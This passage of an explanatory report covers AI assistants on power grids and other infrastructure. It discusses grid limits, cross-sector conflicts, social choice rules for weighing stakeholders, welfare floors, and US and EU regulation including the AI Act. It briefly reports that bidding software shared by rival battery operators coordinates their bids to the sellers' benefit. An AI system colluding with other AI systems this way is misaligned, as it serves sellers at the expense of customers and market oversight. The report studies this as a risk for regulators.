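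A shared limit can protect the grid even when companies' systems behave badly. In Australia, a central calculation every five minutes accepts bids only within the grid's security limits. Staff at AEMC, which makes the market's rules, describe this as a safeguard in their research on AI. But a limit doesn't determine which company may use the available capacity. If only one of the two batteries could charge fast, the total would rise from €400 to €500, and the companies would have to decide which got €400 and which got €100.

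In RAND's simulation, limiting each system's range of action prevented the falls, but the score was about 60 times further below zero than with a few unrestricted AI players. Tapia and colleagues think a wider but still limited range might do better. For markets, AEMC's staff consider limits on automatic bidding but warn that small batteries may benefit from changing their bids often.

Publishing less information could make it harder for sellers to coordinate, and AEMC's staff recommend releasing only what efficient bidding requires. In July 2025, Australia's market operator began publishing more about how full batteries were. Eschenbaum found that the correlation in the timing of bid changes between batteries with the same software in the same region rose from 0.22 to 0.35 afterwards. But bidding also improved, as the share of cases in which at least one tested adjustment to a battery's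 energy bids would have earned its owner more than $1 extra fell from 21.7% to 8.8%.

A system operator could also coordinate the companies directly. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority that could move several players at once might recover the high score. Bidding software shared by rivals also coordinates them, but it benefits the sellers, so the coordinator should have no stake in anyone's profits.

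RAND recommends that regulators create sandboxes, where companies can test AI before using it on the grid. These tests should include many companies' systems at once, because the simulation looked stable with only a few AI players.

### When one network depends on another

AI systems on different networks can also conflict. For example, a water company's assistant might delay pumping until seven in the evening, when electricity is cheaper. If the grid company's assistant then cuts power to the pumps' district at seven, the reservoir may run dry, even though each plan was reasonable on its own.

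In *Conflict-aware collaborative decision support for critical infrastructure*, Mulesa, Chala and colleagues propose checking for such conflicts with an influence matrix. Each entry is a score for how decisions in one sector affect another, and a negative score counts as a conflict if its magnitude exceeds a threshold. In their example, the threshold is 0.4, and energy decisions conflict with both transport (−0.7) and healthcare (−0.9).

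They then compare three energy plans on effectiveness, cost, stability and conflict with other sectors. Cutting production does best on cost but has a conflict score of 0.9. Raising production at peak times has a conflict score of 0.2 and ranks first overall. An expert can change the weights and rerun the ranking.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the matrix is too coarse to choose between plans. It has a single score for how energy decisions affect healthcare, even though cutting production would affect a hospital very differently from raising it. Each plan's conflict score therefore has to come from a separate assessment. The ranking also treats conflict as one weighted criterion among several, so a large enough saving could outweigh harm to a hospital. For the reservoir, a simpler check would be for the water company to share its pumping schedule and minimum water level. The grid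 company's software could then reject any power cut that would take the reservoir below that level.

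## Who may set the trade-off when stakeholders disagree?

A minimum water level would stop the grid company's software from emptying the reservoir, but somebody has to choose the level. The water company would probably set it high, while the grid company would prefer a low one that leaves more districts available for cuts. Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

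### Three stakeholders and a cycle

In an invented example, a grid's owner, the operator on shift and the residents of a district have to pick one of three plans for an overloaded line. The owner cares only about cost, the operator only about switching steps, and the residents only about how many homes depend on a single supply line.

| Plan | Cost | Switching steps | Homes on a single supply line |
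|---|---|---|---|
| P | €10,000 | 12 | 5,000 |
| Q | €40,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
| R | €90,000 | 5 | 0 |

The owner ranks the plans P, Q, R. The operator ranks them Q, R, P, and the residents R, P, Q. If they vote on two plans at a time, P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by two votes to one. Whichever plan the company adopts, two of the three parties would prefer the same other plan.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. If the first vote is between P and Q, P wins and then loses to R. If the first vote is between Q and R, the final winner is P, and if it is between R and P, the final winner is Q. Software that eliminates plans by comparing them in pairs also needs an order, and a programmer may have picked it without considering whom it favours.

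The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that better voting rules cannot remove this kind of trouble altogether. His theorem covers every rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists the conditions he set:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
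- The group ranking is complete and transitive, so it contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

The only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group's preferences always match those of one particular person. An assistant that always followed the owner would meet all four conditions.

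Some conflicts are easier to resolve than the theorem suggests, because people's preferences may follow a pattern. In the earlier four-plan example, the permitted plans run from cheap (A) to protective (C). If each person has a favourite on that scale and likes plans less the further they are from it, majority votes among an odd number of people cannot cycle. The cycle over P, Q and R arises because three separate concerns lead to different rankings.

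### Why copies of a plan can change the winner

The three parties could instead use the Borda count, which gives a plan 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. P, Q and R then tie at 3 points each. If R drops out, P beats Q by two points to one. The ranking of P against Q therefore depends on whether R is available, which violates Arrow's fourth condition.

Developers who train AI on human feedback often use something close to this rule. They pool many people's comparisons and fit a single score, usually with the same formula that turned scores into probabilities in the energy-storage experiment. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and complete freedom to score each option, this method ranks options exactly by their Borda scores. Here, an option's Borda score is the probability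 that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. That may suit a power grid, although critics say it rewards blandness. A bigger problem is that adding a near-copy of one option can change the result. Suppose the software also lists Q2, which is the same as Q but slightly worse for everyone. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, Q gets 6, P gets 5, R gets 4 and Q2 gets 3. Q now wins outright, though nobody has changed their mind about the original plans.

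Halpern and colleagues focus on language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. Grid software also produces near-copies, as it did on the congested Dutch day. A company that trains an assistant on pooled comparisons should therefore group similar plans first, or the kind of plan with the most near-copies may gain an advantage.

### When strength of preference counts

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule receives only rankings. The operator may barely care which plan wins while the residents care a great deal, and rankings cannot show this difference. Each party could instead score the plans from 0 to 10.

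| Plan | Owner | Operator | Residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| R | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

The rankings are the same as before, but P has the highest total, followed by R and then Q. Adding scores never produces a cycle, and removing Q would not change the order of P and R as long as people kept their scores the same.

Somebody has to decide how much one party's points are worth relative to another's. If the residents' points count double, perhaps because there are thousands of residents and one owner, R beats P by 27 to 26. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities under certain assumptions, but it does not determine the weights.

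It also matters what people had in mind when they gave their scores. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the preferences a method collects from people's views about what is best overall, including moral and legal considerations. A resident might score R highly because it protects their own home, or because they think it is fair to the region. Adding up scores based on self-interest may give a rough measure of welfare, but adding up judgments about fairness is closer to counting opinions, and a majority opinion can conflict with a right or a law. The paper also warns against defining what is right as whatever an aggregation rule produces. A company might reasonably choose a rule because it is hard to manipulate, while accepting that it will sometimes give a poor result.

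### Total welfare with a floor

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. The method covers systems that repeatedly choose between two options. Each option has a list of features, such as its cost and how much supply it cuts, and each person n has a list of weights, θₙ, for those features.

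For each choice z, let α_z be the features of the first option minus those of the second, and let p_z be the probability that the system picks the first. The system's impact is

ψ = average over all choices of α_z × (p_z − ½)

Person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ, which means multiplying each weight by the matching entry of ψ and adding the results. The person would have a welfare of 0 if the system tossed a coin every time.

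The internal parameters of a model affect welfare in complicated ways, but welfare is a simple weighted sum of the entries of ψ. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, which they call the impact space. Each point inside it corresponds to exactly one setting of the parameters that matter for the choices the system will face. A designer can therefore work out the best impact first and then find the parameters that produce it. With a social weight wₙ and a floor bₙ for each person, the problem is

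maximise w₁(θ₁ · ψ) + … + w_N(θ_N · ψ), subject to θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for every n

Suppose an assistant faces two kinds of choice equally often. In the first kind, the cheap option gives the company 6 points more than the alternative and the town 4 points less. In the second, the sturdy option gives the town 2 points more and the company 1 point less. If both parties have equal weight, the assistant always picks the cheap option in the first kind and the sturdy option in the second.

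| Policy | Cheap option chosen | Company's welfare | Town's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Highest total, with a floor of 0 for both | 75% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The floor reduces total welfare by a third. It has the same effect as giving the town 1.5 times the company's weight. At that weighting, the two options in the first kind of choice tie, and the floor determines how often the assistant picks each. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in general, a floor adds weight to those who would otherwise fall below it and leaves everyone else's weight unchanged.

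The 75% is a serious weakness on a grid. The floor protects only the town's average, so a company that wants to rule out a disastrous evening needs to limit each outcome too. It would also need a better baseline than coin tosses, such as the town's service before the software was installed. The method allows other floors, so this change only requires a different choice of bₙ.

A floor for a group has a similar weakness. It applies to the group's weighted average preference, so some members can still do badly.

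### The price of honest answers

Stakeholders who know how the method works may exaggerate. If the town claims it would lose 8 points from the cheap option when it would really lose 4, the assistant picks that option only about 58% of the time, the lowest rate that keeps the company at its floor. The town's true welfare then rises from 0 to about 0.33.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also study rules under which nobody can gain by lying. One such rule is to pick a person at random for each choice and do what that person would prefer. Exaggerating achieves nothing, because only the direction of the person's preference matters. But ignoring strength of preference leads to some loss, which they estimated from four sets of real human choices. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a choice. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they split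 evenly.

| Choices about | Majority margin | Welfare lost by following a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which answer from a language model is better | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Who receives donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in a crash | 0.41 | 41.8% |

In theory the loss has no upper limit. It is worst when a few people feel strongly and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way. Patients on ventilators are in that minority if a riskier plan would save other customers a few cents, so the method's average results may understate the loss for power cuts.

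The researchers tested harm floors on the language-model data, which came from 2,387 people. Maximising total welfare, pooling the feedback and following a random person all left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for most of the loss.

"Harm" has a limited meaning in these tests. The people who compared kidney patients were not competing for the kidney, so a low score means only that the system often decided against their judgement. None of the data concerns infrastructure.

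The method also assumes that welfare is a weighted sum of the features. A designer can loosen this assumption by adding features, such as how many percentage points a cut goes beyond the level that forces a clinic to close. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried adding squared features, which clearly improved predictions of people's choices only in the kidney dataset. If the model with squared features is correct, using the simpler one loses at most 4% of welfare on any of the four datasets.

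They leave open who should set the weights and floors. They point out that when developers pool feedback, whoever decides whom to ask is already setting the weights.

### A fair procedure instead of a correct answer

Several philosophers think it is a mistake to look for the correct trade-off. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* holds that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than true principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) go further in *A Matter of Principle?*, arguing that AI should be aligned with the principles that fair processes produce. They think this approach is easier to justify to the public and more sensitive to context than a single standard such as following human intentions.

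LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a matter of governance, asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up. Even a perfectly transparent system with a well-specified goal can serve one group while harming another, so LaCroix wants institutions in which the affected communities can contest and change the objectives. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that neither crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, nor a written constitution for the AI gives its decisions enough political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree.

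A grid company could apply these ideas by convening a panel of customers, hospitals and businesses every spring. The panel would agree on a limit on the power cut any district could face and an acceptable range for the value in euros of each unit of lost supply. The software would apply both until the next review. A resident who thought the limit was too high could still accept it as the result of a fair process.

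But the company would have to design the panel. Suppose it covers one district of 60,000 people and two of 20,000, and the large one disagrees with the others. The small districts win if each district has one vote, but the large one wins if votes are proportional to population. Großmann (2026) makes this objection to Gabriel and Keeling's view in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. A fair process is more plausible than a single correct set of values, but the problem is then how to define a fair process. Großmann also cites Baum and Slavkovik, who argue that combining people's preferences can move value choices elsewhere without eliminating them.

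The objection is right, but moving the choice can still be worthwhile. Residents can understand a dispute over seats on a panel more easily than one over a coefficient in a program. They may also find it easier to agree on a voting rule before anyone knows which power line will fail than to agree on who should lose power once one has failed.

A procedure also needs a rule for what happens if the parties don't agree. The seven Colorado River states had years to reach an agreement, and when they failed to, the federal government decided for them. A grid company's panel would bargain differently if last year's ceiling stayed in place without a deal than if the company could then set its own ceiling.

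### Limits and rankings that the law already sets

A panel would start with part of the specification already fixed by law. The clearest example is N-1 security, which the EU's grid operation rules treat as a constraint. In North America, mandatory standards set by the reliability organisation NERC also require grid operators to stay within security limits and to reassess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. These standards bind the operator whether the advice comes from a colleague or an AI system.

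Emergency rules tend to work as rankings. The EU's emergency code for electricity, Regulation 2017/2196, requires each transmission company to have a list of high-priority users and terms for disconnecting them, which in effect creates a lexicographic order with those users at the top. The company proposes the list, or the principles behind it, and a national authority approves the proposal.

Suppose a region is 120 MW short of electricity, and the rules protect a hospital using 10 MW first, homes using 300 MW second and a data centre using 90 MW last. The operator has to cut the whole data centre and 30 MW of homes. If it instead cut the users willing to pay least per megawatt-hour, and those were the homes, it would cut 120 MW of homes and leave the data centre running. Under the ranking, the operator can't do this, however much the data centre would pay.

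A ranking of who deserves protection differs from a list of whom to disconnect first. If there is a shortage because the power lines into one area are full, and the data centre is outside that area, disconnecting it would not help. Software that minimises cuts to the hospital, then the homes, then the data centre would leave the data centre on, while software that works down a disconnection list would switch it off and still have to cut power to the homes.

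Priority may also have little to do with need. NERC's emergency standard requires operators to limit the overlap between the circuits they may cut and those that supply loads essential to the grid's reliability. These loads include certain gas facilities, because cutting their power can deprive power stations of fuel and worsen the shortage. A hospital is not essential in that sense, so its protection must come from state rules or the utility's own list. Texas has a register of residents who depend on electrical medical equipment, but being on it does not guarantee supply.

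### Data centres in Texas

In 2025, Texas changed its emergency rules for the largest electricity customers. Senate Bill 6 covers sites with a demand of at least 75 MW in the region run by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. Many of these sites are data centres. If a site connects after 31 December 2025, its utility must have the equipment and procedures to reduce the site's demand during load shedding. Critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities are exempt.

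The law also provides for two steps before forced cuts. When ERCOT expects an emergency, it is to buy voluntary reductions from large customers, presumably those who lose little by going without power. It can also require sites with substantial backup generators to use them or reduce their demand.

The law makes large sites such as data centres available for power cuts, but it does not require every large site to be at zero before any home loses power. People sometimes describe it as putting data centres first in line, which is close to its purpose, but it leaves much of the detail to the state's utility commission and the utilities' own procedures. It also does not determine which homes come next. An assistant for a Texas control room could therefore follow the law on large sites, but somebody would still have to choose a rule for sharing the remaining cuts among neighbourhoods.

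### American guidance on AI

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure. It recommends that operators assess the risks of each use, keep humans overseeing the AI, be open with customers about using it and measure its effects. An operator that followed these recommendations would know more about who loses from its decisions, but the framework has no rule for weighing those losses against savings.

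In December 2025, the DHS's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and Australian and other partners issued guidance on AI in the systems that control physical equipment. Its principles cover understanding the technology, deciding whether a use is justified, setting up governance, and building in oversight and ways to fail safely. Like the framework, the guidance is about managing risk. Both help against an assistant that fails or that an attacker corrupts, but an assistant that works perfectly and always cuts off the same district could comply with either.

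### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether the Act covers a control-room assistant therefore depends largely on what counts as a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended that definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or efficiency do not qualify. The provider determines the intended purpose, so it could try to avoid the rules by describing its product as an optimiser, although the failure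 criterion limits this.

Draft guidelines from the European Commission interpreted the definition narrowly shortly before the amendments became law. To meet it, a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the state must have designated the company using it as a critical entity, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a June 2026 summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The draft treats software that detects anomalies in grid stability as high-risk. It excludes software that forecasts demand to optimise the grid if other systems handle the core safety functions. Traffic software is high-risk if it adjusts the lights, but not if it only offers insights.

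Decision support falls between these examples. An assistant that selects districts for load shedding helps prevent a collapse, so it probably counts as a safety component. A tool such as GridOptions is harder to classify because it helps keep lines within their limits but only makes suggestions.

The Act's requirements for a high-risk system include risk management, documentation, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The provider must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is acceptable. This duty could rule out some plans, but it does not determine whether sparing a district a 50-point cut is worth €100,000.

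Railways and air traffic come under different provisions. Where AI is a safety component of a product covered by EU rail or aviation law, only a few articles of the amended AI Act apply directly. Most of the requirements have to come through that sector's own law.

The amendments also changed the dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current timetable:

| AI system | High-risk rules apply from |
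|---|---|
| Safety components in electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

These dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. According to McCann FitzGerald, a system in use before its date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A grid company that installs an assistant in 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore avoid the requirements for years.

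Residents gain little from the Act even when it does apply. It requires public bodies and providers of public services to assess the effects of many kinds of high-risk AI on fundamental rights, but it exempts critical infrastructure, and the 2026 changes to that article kept the exemption. The 2024 Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but not when the AI is used in critical infrastructure. Residents who lose power because of an AI assistant's advice would have to turn to energy law or the utility's regulator to find out why.
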